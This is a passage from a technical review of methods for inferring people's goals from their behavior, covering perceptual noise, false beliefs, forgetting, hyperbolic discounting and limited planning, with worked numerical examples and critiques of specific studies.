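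A person's cursor may lag behind the blob and wobble around it because the person cannot see the blob well, has an unsteady hand, or is avoiding the effort of large, quick movements. The ideal observer model allows only for the first reason. When Straub and Rothkopf simulated people who had unsteady hands and avoided effort, both models that leave out effort overestimated the perceptual noise, and the ideal observer model overestimated it more.

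False beliefs affect behavior in distinctive ways. The blob took random steps, with no tendency to keep going in the same direction, so someone who thinks it has momentum will move the cursor past it and then have to come back. Two of the three participants behaved as though the blob had some momentum, and the third showed almost no sign of this belief.

Under every model, the perceptual noise estimated from tracking was larger than the noise measured in the separate test, but the richest model came closest. Straub and Rothkopf first published ratios of the tracking estimates to the test values that were half their correct size. In the separate test, a person compares two noisy impressions, so the noise in the comparison is √2 times the noise in each impression and has to be divided by √2 to find the noise in one. Straub and Rothkopf (2024) reported in *Correction* that their code had multiplied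 by √2 instead, which doubled the test values. The table shows how many times larger the tracking estimates were.

| | Ideal observer | Subjective actor |
|---|---|---|
| Five clearer blobs, first published | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| Five clearer blobs, corrected | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| Faintest blob, first published | 2.93 | 2.20 |
| Faintest blob, corrected | 5.87 | 4.40 |

The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes the result much weaker. For the clearer blobs, the richest model removed nearly three quarters of the excess over the separate test in the original figures. In the corrected figures it removes less than half, and its estimates are still more than twice as large as they should be if the two tasks measure the same thing.

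In simulations, two minutes of tracking were enough to estimate perceptual noise to between about 20% below and 30% above the true value, so a shortage of data does not explain the remaining gap. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may give up on tracking a very faint blob even though they can still see it, or that their vision may average over a longer time when the blob is faint. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that a person's perceptual errors are independent from one frame to the next, at 60 frames a second. Some of the gap may not come from the model, since standard perceptual tests also often disagree with one another.

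The richest model also predicted the movements best for all three people. Straub and Rothkopf compared how the cursor's velocity followed the blob's in real and simulated tracking, and the correlation was 0.86 for the richest model and 0.61 for the ideal observer. In a second experiment, three people tracked a target with a finger. The richest model predicted best for two of them, and the version without false beliefs did best for the third. So a model can predict behavior clearly better than the alternatives and still give a value for perceptual noise that is off by a factor of two.

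This comparison tests a limitation, not a goal. There is no separate measurement of how much the participants disliked moving the mouse. The effort cost is estimated from the same cursor movements as the perceptual noise, so anything that inflates one estimate may distort the other.

### Acting sensibly on a wrong idea of the task

A person can misunderstand a task in many ways besides holding a false belief about a blob. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) call behavior "rational but not optimal" if it is the best choice given the person's own idea of the task, even when that idea is wrong. Inverse rational control infers this idea along with the reward. It uses two sets of numbers, φ and θ. The experimenter knows φ, which describes how the world works. θ describes how the person thinks the world works,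 what they want and how noisy they think their senses are. What happens after each action depends on φ, while the person's beliefs and choices depend on θ.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task that neuroscientists use with animals. A target called a firefly flashes briefly somewhere on a virtual plain, and the animal has to steer to where it was and stop. The ground has no lasting landmarks, so the animal can judge how far it has gone only from how fast the ground seems to move past. The inference has three steps:

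1. The observer trains a neural network on a whole family of such tasks, with θ as one of its inputs. For any θ and any belief about where the firefly is, the network then gives the best action. This takes a long time but only has to happen once.
2. For a guess at θ, the observer simulates many versions of what the animal might have seen and believed along each recorded path.
3. The observer works out how probable the recorded actions are given those beliefs, adjusts θ to make them more probable, and returns to the second step.

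The method closely recovered the agents' values of θ from 500 simulated fireflies, each with 5 to 15 recorded steps. Kwon and colleagues did not apply it to real animals or people and had no rival method to compare it with.

Suppose a person heads for a firefly 10 meters away and stops after 8. They may think the last two meters aren't worth the effort, or they may think they move 25% faster than they do and so believe they have arrived. Each explanation corresponds to a possible value of θ. Landmarks would help distinguish the two, because someone who had misjudged their speed would see the mistake and keep going.

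In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) acknowledge that inferring both a person's reward and their idea of the world has no unique answer in general. They restrict the possibilities by assuming that the person understands the structure of the task and is wrong only about some of the numbers in it. They warn that a fit to real data does not show that the person meets this assumption. For example, someone might think the firefly keeps moving after it disappears. If the fireflies are stationary in every task in the family, no value of θ describes this person, but the method would still return a best-fitting one.

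### Misjudging how a device responds

A person using an unfamiliar device may know what they want and see everything clearly, but be wrong about what the controls do. Suppose someone moves a robot arm by pressing a button, and thinks each press moves it 2 centimeters when it really moves 4. They want a cup that is 10 centimeters away, so they quickly press five times, and the arm travels 20. An observer who assumes the person understands the arm will infer that they wanted whatever is 20 centimeters away. But if the observer had earlier asked them to move the arm to a marker 6 centimeters away and seen them press three times, the observer would know that they expect 2 centimeters per press, and so were aiming for the cup 10 centimeters away.

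*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the same two stages for tasks with many steps. It starts from the Boltzmann-rational model but computes the value of each action from what the person thinks the action will do. In the first stage, the person pursues known goals, and the observer finds the beliefs about the device that make the person's actions most likely. In the second, the observer keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the unknown reward.

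The first stage needs data from several known goals. If the observer has only seen the person aim for the 6-centimeter marker, the data also fit someone who thinks the arm will end up at that marker whatever they do. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each control to do something that one of the controls actually does, as when someone mixes up two buttons. This made the inferred beliefs more accurate when the person's idea of the device was close to the truth.

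Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated users who moved around a grid with a wrong idea of the controls. When the observer assumed that the users understood the controls, it inferred the wrong rewards. When it first learned the users' beliefs from behavior with known goals, it inferred the rewards accurately. A third method, which learned the beliefs and rewards together, did better than guessing but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues note that this fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that an observer cannot separate a person's reward from how they pursue it using behavior alone.

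Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. In the best-fitting model, they thought the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues then built a system that used this model to help the players. Each time a player pressed a control, the system worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go next and carried out whichever action would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

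The system did not need to know the players' goals and did not try to infer them, so the evidence that this approach improves inferred rewards comes only from the simulations. The results also do not prove that the players had false beliefs. The spacecraft flew 30% more slowly with the system's help, which would make the game easier for anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may understand a device perfectly but plan with a simplified version of it because the full version is too hard. An explanation of the controls may be enough to correct a false belief, but a person who reacts slowly or finds the planning difficult will still need help after it.

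The method also assumes that the person's idea of how the device works stays the same. This is reasonable for someone who has practiced and still finds the controls confusing, but not for a beginner, who will learn from each crash.

### Expecting a short distance or preferring one

Expectations can affect behavior in the same way as preferences. Suppose that Carla and David are throwing bean bags at targets whose distances they cannot see exactly. Each combines what they see with what they expect, and the best way to do this is to estimate the distance as

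w · (distance seen) + (1 − w) · (distance expected), where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of their perceptual errors, and σ₀ is how much they expect the distances to vary. The worse they see, the more they should rely on what they expect. For both of them σ₀ is 2 meters, and in moderate light σ is 1 meter, so w is 0.8.

Carla expects targets to be about 5 meters away, and she throws to her best estimate. David expects them to be about 8 meters away, but he is worried about a window behind them. He wants to minimize the squared miss in meters plus 1.2 for every meter the bag travels, so he throws 0.6 meters short of his estimate. For a target at distance D, Carla's throws land on average at 0.8D + 0.2 · 5, and David's at 0.8D + 0.2 · 8 − 0.6. Both equal 0.8D + 1. In this light they throw identically at every distance, so watching more throws would not help an observer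 tell them apart.

Changing the light does help, because it changes how much they rely on their expectations but not how David feels about the window. The table shows where their throws land on average when the target is 10 meters away.

| Light | σ | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 10.0 m | 9.4 m |
| Moderate | 1 m | 9.0 m | 9.0 m |
| Poor | 2 m | 7.5 m | 8.4 m |

A machine that could measure the distance exactly should throw 10 meters for Carla and 9.4 meters for David. If the observer had watched them only in moderate light and concluded that David was like Carla, the machine's throw for David would land 0.6 meters too close to the window.

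In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) found the same confusion in a more realistic model, in which perceptual and motor errors grow with distance. They simulated people who fell short of a target, then tried to infer both what these people expected and how much more they disliked overshooting than undershooting. The two estimates were strongly correlated, because a low expectation and a strong dislike of overshooting explained the data about equally well. Across 100 simulated data sets, knowing either quantity made the estimate of the other more accurate.

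They then simulated a person with an effort cost, who also tends to fall short. An observer who saw 45 trials at each of two levels of perceptual noise could estimate both the expectation and the effort cost well. When the observer saw 90 trials at only one of the levels, both estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

This design works only if the person's costs and expectations stay the same when their view gets worse. In the tracking study, Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may put in less effort when a target is faint. If so, their apparent effort cost changes at the same time as the perceptual noise, and the comparison no longer separates the two. An experimenter could reduce this risk by using noise levels at which people still find the task worth doing.

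Straub and colleagues also fitted the model to people who threw bean bags, slid a virtual puck or produced a given force. They tried seven cost functions. To make fitting fast enough, they trained a neural network to approximate the best action for a wide range of costs and beliefs. Training took about ten minutes, and fitting 60 trials then took about ten seconds.

Their results for one person from each task show how much the answer can depend on the choice of cost function. The bean bag thrower overshot near targets and undershot distant ones, which the model explained as the effect of expecting a distance close to the true average. For the person with the puck, the data did not clearly favor any of the cost functions. For the person producing forces, different cost functions led to very different conclusions about what that person expected, which an observer who had tried only one would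 not have noticed.

### Forgetting

Someone may also see a thing and then forget it. A woman who goes back twice to check that her front door is locked probably does so because she can't remember locking it, not because she enjoys checking. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), Zhu, Katt and Kaski treat this kind of behavior as a sensible response to a poor memory.

Their simulated users move through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of the two arms at the top contains the reward, so a user has to look at the object, remember it and walk to the correct arm. At each step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, which here stands for the rate of forgetting. If θ is 0.4, the user has a 22% chance of still remembering a single sighting after three steps. If the user looks at the object for three steps in a row, the chance of remembering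 at least one sighting three steps after the last look is 37%.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each level of forgetting, θ. Users with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right arm. With θ = 0.4, they spent longer looking. With θ = 0.7, they sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check. With θ = 1, looking was useless, so they went straight up and guessed. An observer who assumed perfect memory would struggle to explain the return trips without supposing that the users liked the room at the bottom.

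To infer θ, the observer keeps a list of possible values and, for each one, simulates many possible states of the user's memory. After every step, it gives more weight to the states that made the user's latest action likely. For a user with θ = 0.4, the observer at first could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two lead to similar behavior. Averaged over all users, the error after 100 steps was less than 0.01. This accuracy is partly due to an easy test, because the true value was always one of the 11 on the observer's list, and the observer was given the maze, the reward and how memories disappeared.

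Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that was given the reward's location. It could remind users of what they had seen, for a small penalty, or tell them which way to go, for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone if they forgot little, to give moderately forgetful users reminders and some directions, and to rely more on directions if users would forget a reminder almost at once. An assistant that modeled the same mistakes as random errors would have no basis for predicting that a reminder could help.

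No real people took part in this work. Unlike many people, the simulated users know exactly how forgetful they are and plan accordingly. Someone who overestimates their memory might glance at the object once and walk off confidently, and the observer would at first infer that they had a good memory.

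## Allowing for biased choice and limited planning

A person can see the world accurately, remember it well and still act against their own plans. For example, someone might buy vegetables on Sunday for the week's dinners, then order pizza on Tuesday. An observer who counted only the orders would conclude that this person prefers pizza, although the shopping suggests a preference for vegetables. One prominent explanation is that people discount the future in a way that makes their preferences change as a reward gets closer.

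### Preferences that reverse with time

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, an immediate reward of 6 is worth more than a reward of 10 in two days, which is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3. If both rewards are delayed by five more days, the 10 arrives in seven days and is worth 10/8, or 1.25, while the 6 arrives in five days and is worth 6/6, or 1. The person now prefers to wait for the 10, but will switch to the 6 once it is less than two days away, because at two days both rewards are worth 2.

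Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because five extra days would shrink both options in the same proportion.

The weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in the gym example follow the hyperbolic formula with k = 1, and people with those weights behaved differently depending on whether they foresaw their own change of mind. Evans and colleagues call people who foresee it sophisticated and people who don't naive. In their model, the person's value for taking action a in state s, at delay d from now, is

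EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person assumes they will still measure delays from today, so they predict a′ using the delay d + 1. A sophisticated person knows they will measure delays from the moment they reach s′, so they predict a′ using a delay of zero. Both types then choose actions using the Boltzmann formula.

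### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues apply this model to people walking to lunch on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route toward the café, which passes one of the donut shops, and she goes into that shop. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids it.

Alice's walk makes little sense if she knew exactly what she wanted. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. An observer who allows only for random mistakes has to assume she made a large error.

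Some invented numbers show how discounting explains both walks. Suppose a donut is worth 6, k is 1, and each step counts as one unit of delay. The nearer donut shop is four steps away and the one on the way to the café is five. The café is seven steps away by the short route and nine by the long one. The table shows what each woman does for different values of the café, leaving out random errors.

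| Value of the café | Alice (naive) | Beth (sophisticated) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.6 | Goes to the nearer donut shop | Goes to the nearer donut shop |
| 9.6 to 12 | Sets off for the café, stops for a donut | Goes to the nearer donut shop |
| 12 to 18 | Sets off for the café, stops for a donut | Takes the long route to the café |
| Above 18 | Takes the short route to the café | Takes the short route to the café |

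At the start, the nearer donut is worth 6/5, or 1.2, to Alice, so she heads for the café if an eighth of its value is more than 1.2. At the door of the second donut shop, the donut is worth its full 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only a third of its value, so she stops for the donut if that third is less than 6. Her walk therefore implies that she values the café at between 9.6 and 18, which is at least one and a half times the value of the donut she ate.

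Alice's walk leads to the same conclusion in the model of Evans and colleagues. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to have resisted the donuts. Their model also gives each restaurant a second reward one step after arrival, so it can represent food that is tempting now and regrettable later.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

An observer does not know in advance that Alice is naive or that k is 1. Evans and colleagues therefore jointly infer the rewards, the person's beliefs about which places are open, the discount rate k, the amount of random error, and the person's type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting). They initially treat every value in a fixed range as equally likely, then compute how well each combination explains the walk.

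The inference produces a set of competing explanations. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The second explanation works only if she likes noodles. If she knew about the closure, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. A higher discount rate can also offset a higher value for the café. With k = 2 in the invented example, a walker gives in at the donut shop's door unless the café is worth more than 30, rather than 18, so a more impatient person can like the café much more and still stop for a donut.

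In one case, the full model reverses the inferred preference. One person makes three trips, eating donuts on two and taking Beth's route to the vegetarian café on the third. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as an error. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because someone who wants donuts would have little reason to detour around a donut shop. This probability rises if the observer assumes beforehand that large random errors are unlikely.

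### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice is fictional, so she has no true preferences to check an inference against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, reasoning that people have experience interpreting one another's everyday choices.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above alternatives such as a wish for variety.

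Unlike the first experiment, the second did not show people earlier trips or tell them whether the walker's beliefs were correct. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in writing, and 40 explained Beth's. They mostly mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut shop better than the other, and less often temptation. The model ranked the explanations similarly. It ranked temptation lower because that explanation requires the café's value to fall in a narrow range, as the invented example also shows.

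In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three trips and said which place the person preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 0.59. This is weaker support than it looks, because the reported margin of 7 points either way includes an even split, and if each participant answered once, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points. The model's 0.59 is also a probability rather than a share of answers, so if every participant had been 59% sure of the café, all 50 should have chosen it.

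The experiments show that many people do more than count choices. They also suggest that people explain choices by temptation when they know the walker's usual tastes, and prefer a simpler explanation when they don't. But a model can agree with human judges and still be wrong about the person observed, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judges supply normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, and a model that matches the judges adopts those assumptions.

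### Which preference counts as the goal

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted reward as what a person really prefers. This favors Alice's preference when she set off for the café over her preference at the donut shop's door, and we can't justify that choice by observing her walk. A hyperbolic discounting model represents a person as a series of selves who disagree, so an adviser has to decide which of them to serve.

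Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, makes the choice explicit by giving the person two sets of rewards. Suppose the person is trying to keep to a diet. An impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while a deliberate system values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. The deliberate system decides, but loses ψ for each unit of reward it denies the impulsive one. For a snack now, the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person picks the smoothie if ψ is below 2. For a snack tomorrow, the deliberate system multiplies its rewards by 0.99 and the impulsive system by 0.6. The smoothie is then worth 0.99 − 0.6ψ and the donut −0.99, so the person picks the smoothie if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

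Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks by such people from each starting square of a grid that contained both snacks, and gave the observer their true discount rates. A standard observer inferred that they liked donuts, because those who started near the donut ate it. An observer with the correct two-system model inferred that only their impulsive system liked them. The two inferences would lead to opposite advice about whether to offer these people a donut or nothing.

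Assuming the right general kind of bias was not always enough to infer preferences correctly. In one version of the model, the impulsive system expects to get its way from the next step on. In another, it correctly expects the deliberate system to overrule it. An observer who assumed the second version still ranked the preferences correctly when the first was true. But an observer who assumed the first version when the second was true reached wrong conclusions, like those of the standard observer.

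The people were simulated and followed the formulas exactly, and Peysakhovich defines their true goals as the deliberate system's rewards. Someone who loves donuts and diets only to please a relative could take the same walks. Modeling the bias changes the inferred goal here, but the modeler has to assume which system's rewards are the person's true goals, because the data can't determine this.

### Not looking far enough ahead

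A person may also pass up a good outcome because they never worked out that they could reach it, which can look like impatience. With k = 1, a reward of 100 five steps away is worth 16.7 to an impatient person, who will choose it over an immediate reward of 6. Someone who plans only three steps ahead will take the 6, however large the distant reward is. Telling this person about the distant reward should change their choice, whereas an impatient person has already taken it into account.

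A simple way to model limited planning is to assume that a person ignores every reward beyond some number of steps. But in many tasks the only reward comes at the end, so a person modeled this way would have no reason to move until they were nearly there. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a more realistic model, in which the person plans for a while, carries out the unfinished plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

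The amount of planning varies at random. The person considers possible future states one at a time and may give up after any of them. With the settings that Tan and colleagues used for most of their simulations, the person considers about 38 states on average. They are more likely to explore a state s if it seems to lead cheaply to the goal:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the cost from there to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the person heads for the last state they picked, which is usually promising.

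This lets an observer learn from failure. One task is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys, and three colored gems. In one example, a player heading for the blue gem uses a key on the first door without realizing that they needed to collect two other keys first, and can then no longer reach the gem. If the observer assumed that players work out the whole route, they would count this as evidence against blue, since someone who wanted the blue gem would not have wasted the key. An observer who expects unfinished plans would instead infer that the player wanted blue and did not look far enough ahead.

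The observer reweights its hypotheses after every move, as in the study of forgetful users. Here each hypothesis consists of a goal and a partial plan. The observer extends a plan only when the player has moved past its end, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every possible goal.

Tan and colleagues compared the method's judgments with those of eight people, who watched ten paths through the maze and guessed every six steps which gem the player wanted. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. The method's judgments correlated 0.89 with the average human judgment, versus 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational observer. When one player turned back to fetch a second key, people changed their guess to a different gem, but the Boltzmann observer still favored the old one because it treated the return as a random error.

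The accuracy results are less one-sided. The next table shows the percentage of simulated players whose true goal each observer ranked first, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path.

| Task | Limited planner, one quarter | Boltzmann, one quarter | Limited planner, three quarters | Boltzmann, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
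| Doors, keys and gems | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

The limited-planning model usually identified the goal sooner, but by the later point the Boltzmann model was right more often in all four tasks. The Boltzmann model had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers gave it the paths beforehand so that it could focus its calculations on the relevant states. Without that help, it did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks. However, some of the paths came from the same limited planner that the limited-planning model assumes. The clearest benefit of modeling a person who plans a little at a time is that it takes the observer much less computation.

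Tan and colleagues also tried the method on 30 paths from each of five real people. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the blocks. These results are encouraging for such a simple model, although the comparison with the Boltzmann model used only simulated players.

### Estimating how much a person plans

People differ in how far they plan, and the same person plans more on some occasions than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates how much a person plans along with the reward. To show why this is needed, the paper describes a person who can walk to a blue star or an orange one. The person goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but chooses the blue one when the orange star is just as close and the route to it is harder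 to work out.

If this person picks orange in 90% of easy mazes and 10% of hard ones, an observer who sees equal numbers of each and fits one Boltzmann model will find an overall rate of 50% and infer no preference. Letting β vary from maze to maze does not solve this, because a low β can bring the rate of choosing the favorite down to 50% but no lower. An observer who allows for limited search can explain both rates by inferring that the person strongly prefers orange but that their search often fails in hard mazes. In this case, modeling the limitation changes the inferred goal and also shows how to help, since a hint about the first turn would be enough.

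Jacob and colleagues assume that the person runs a planning procedure that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The probability of an action is then an average over possible budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) · P(a | s, R, b)

R is the reward and P(b) is how often this person plans for b steps. A procedure that runs for 20 steps also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps, so the observer can test all the budgets by running only the largest.

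In simulated mazes with five exits, five agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, and it recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's noise parameter did not differ significantly between the agent that looked one step ahead and the one that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues evaluated the predicted moves and the budgets, but not the inferred values of the exits. They suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in those values. If so, an observer can know almost exactly how far someone plans and still be wrong about what they want.

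In their two tests on human data, the budget model and the Boltzmann model performed almost equally well. One test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps the speaker takes in reasoning about the listener. The test is unusually useful because the speaker's goal, the target color, is on record. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the target in 84.0% of rounds and the Boltzmann model in 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, so a better account of that reasoning could do little to improve the results.

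In the other test, on chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that players want to win and inferred only how much they search. Their model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an earlier model that varied a different part of the search and 42.1% for a model with no search.

The estimated budgets were more informative than the predictions. The budgets rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. In the color game, the weakest speakers were entirely literal under the model, while the stronger ones sometimes thought about how the listener would interpret them. A tutor could use that information even though it hardly improves predictions of the next move.

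### Short horizons and narrow attention

Planning limits also appear in models of everyday travel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of route prediction, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024). A model with a ten-step horizon that moves forward with the traveler predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon. This is a good reason to use the shorter horizon, but it doesn't show that drivers plan ten steps ahead, because a driver who planned the whole trip could often take the same roads.

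Someone may also plan well but leave things out because they did not notice them. Kim and colleagues point to *Estimating Cognitive Biases with Attention-Aware Inverse Planning* (2025), in which Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues aim mainly to infer a person's attentional biases from behavior. An observer who wants to infer the person's goals needs to account for these biases to avoid mistaking a careless act for a deliberate one.

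A driver who passes very close to a parked van may not care about leaving space, or may not have noticed the van. Say that drivers who care swerve 90% of the time when they notice a van and 10% of the time when they don't, and drivers who don't care swerve 10% of the time in either case. If the observer assumes that half of drivers care and that everyone notices every van, there is a 90% chance, after one close pass, that this driver doesn't care. If drivers notice only half of the vans, the chance is 64%. The observer could learn more by comparing how the driver behaves on quiet and busy streets. A driver who leaves plenty of room on a quiet street, where there is little else to look at, probably does care.

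### Foresight that depends on the situation

Kim and colleagues allow the planning horizon to change from moment to moment. They start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that repeats two steps. It first trains a classifier to tell a person's recorded actions from those of a simulated person, and uses the classifier's score for each action as the reward. It then trains the simulated person to earn more of that reward, which makes it act more like the real one.

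Their version trains four simulated people who share one reward but have different planning depths. Each adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. After this training, the researchers freeze the reward and the four policies and fit a small network, called a router, that gives each depth h a probability in each state:

P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) · P(a | s, h)

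Kim and colleagues tested it on two video games, fitting a separate model to each player. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads on foot. They earned points for progress and for time left over, and lost points if a car hit them. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and scored more at higher speeds. The planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the player's on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

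| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth throughout | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

State-dependent foresight improved on the standard method by about ten points for pedestrians and nine for drivers. It also gave a higher probability to the players' actions. The fairest test of whether depth changes within an episode is the comparison with the method in the third row, which uses the same four policies and the same number of parameters. State-dependent foresight improved on that method by three points for pedestrians and four for drivers.

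Plain imitation, which learns to copy actions without inferring their purpose, still predicted better. On the highway, drivers pressed nothing in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so an observer who always guessed "nothing" would match plain imitation's score and beat every method that inferred a reward. This kind of accuracy is therefore a weak measure of how well a method predicts the rare moments when a driver brakes or changes lanes. The methods' results were closer together when the simulated drivers played whole episodes by themselves. The share of drivers who overtook every car differed from the real share by an average of 0.119 with the new method, 0.123 with the standard one and 0.141 with plain imitation.

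### Better predictions, almost the same goal

The middle three rows of that table all use the same reward. The router receives the reward only after the reward is fixed, so the extra accuracy the router provides comes entirely from a better account of how the player acts on the reward, not from a better idea of what the player wants.

Training the reward jointly with the four policies could still have changed the inferred goal compared with the standard method. To test this, Kim and colleagues scored all five possible actions in each player's recorded states under both methods' rewards and correlated the two sets of scores. They did the same for repeated runs of a single method, which differ only because of randomness in training.

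| Rewards compared | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| New method and standard method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs of the new method | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Repeated runs of the standard method | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For drivers, switching to the new method changed the reward about as much as running the same method again. For pedestrians, switching changed it slightly more. The two methods agreed with each other less than repeated runs of the new method did for 46 of the 52 players. This may reflect a small real difference, but the comparison doesn't show which reward is closer to what the pedestrians wanted.

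The agreement also comes partly from how the methods work. Both use the same small network for the reward, and the researchers gave both the same penalty for collisions and, for pedestrians, the same bonus for finishing, so neither method had to discover that part of the goal. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of one person in one game. They do not claim it is the player's true reward or use it in new environments. This limit is sensible, but it gives up the advantage that a reward has over a copied policy.

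The rewards don't simply copy the behavior. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten kinds by whether the player was on a road and how close the cars were. In six of them, players waited more often than they stepped forward, yet both methods' rewards favored stepping forward in all ten. People wait at a road because they want to cross safely, and both methods attribute the waiting to planning rather than to a preference for standing still.

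This may explain why foresight mattered so little to the inferred goal. A pedestrian who looks two steps ahead and one who looks ten both want to go forward, and they differ mainly in when they go. Alice's and the star seeker's limitations, however, repeatedly lead them to an option they like less. Modeling a limitation is most likely to change the inferred goal when the limitation favors one outcome over another.

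### Is the inferred depth real?

If the inferred planning depths are accurate, they could be useful even where they don't change the inferred goal. Kim and colleagues found that pedestrians whose planning depth varied less between situations reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30). On the highway, drivers who described themselves as more impulsive increased their planning depth more when a car was close ahead (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for their scores).

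These findings are fragile. The anxiety correlation weakened to −0.23 after the same adjustment for score, and chance could easily produce a correlation of that strength in a group of this size. The result also depended on how long the researchers trained the router. When they stopped training where predictions on new maps were best, the correlation was only −0.08. They chose a longer training time partly because it made the depth measures more consistent across runs, though predictions were slightly worse. On the highway, the change in depth near other cars was hard to reproduce, with correlations of about 0.2 between runs.

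Depth is also hard to interpret in this model. Each simulated person counts rewards for a set number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rest. If that estimate were perfect, the number of steps would make no difference on average, because the estimate would already account for all later rewards. The four policies differ because their estimates are imperfect. Depth therefore measures how much a simulated person relied on those estimates in training, which may not correspond to how far a real pedestrian thinks ahead.

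Kim and colleagues propose testing this by changing how far ahead a person can plan, for example with time pressure. If the model is right, hurrying players should reduce their inferred planning depth but leave their inferred reward the same. If the inferred reward changes too, the model may be wrongly attributing some of the effect of time pressure to a change in what players want. An experimenter could also keep the time limit fixed and make the penalty for collisions ten times as large. The inferred reward should then change, but the inferred depth should change only if players think harder about the cars.

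## Working out what a wrong model does to the inferred goal

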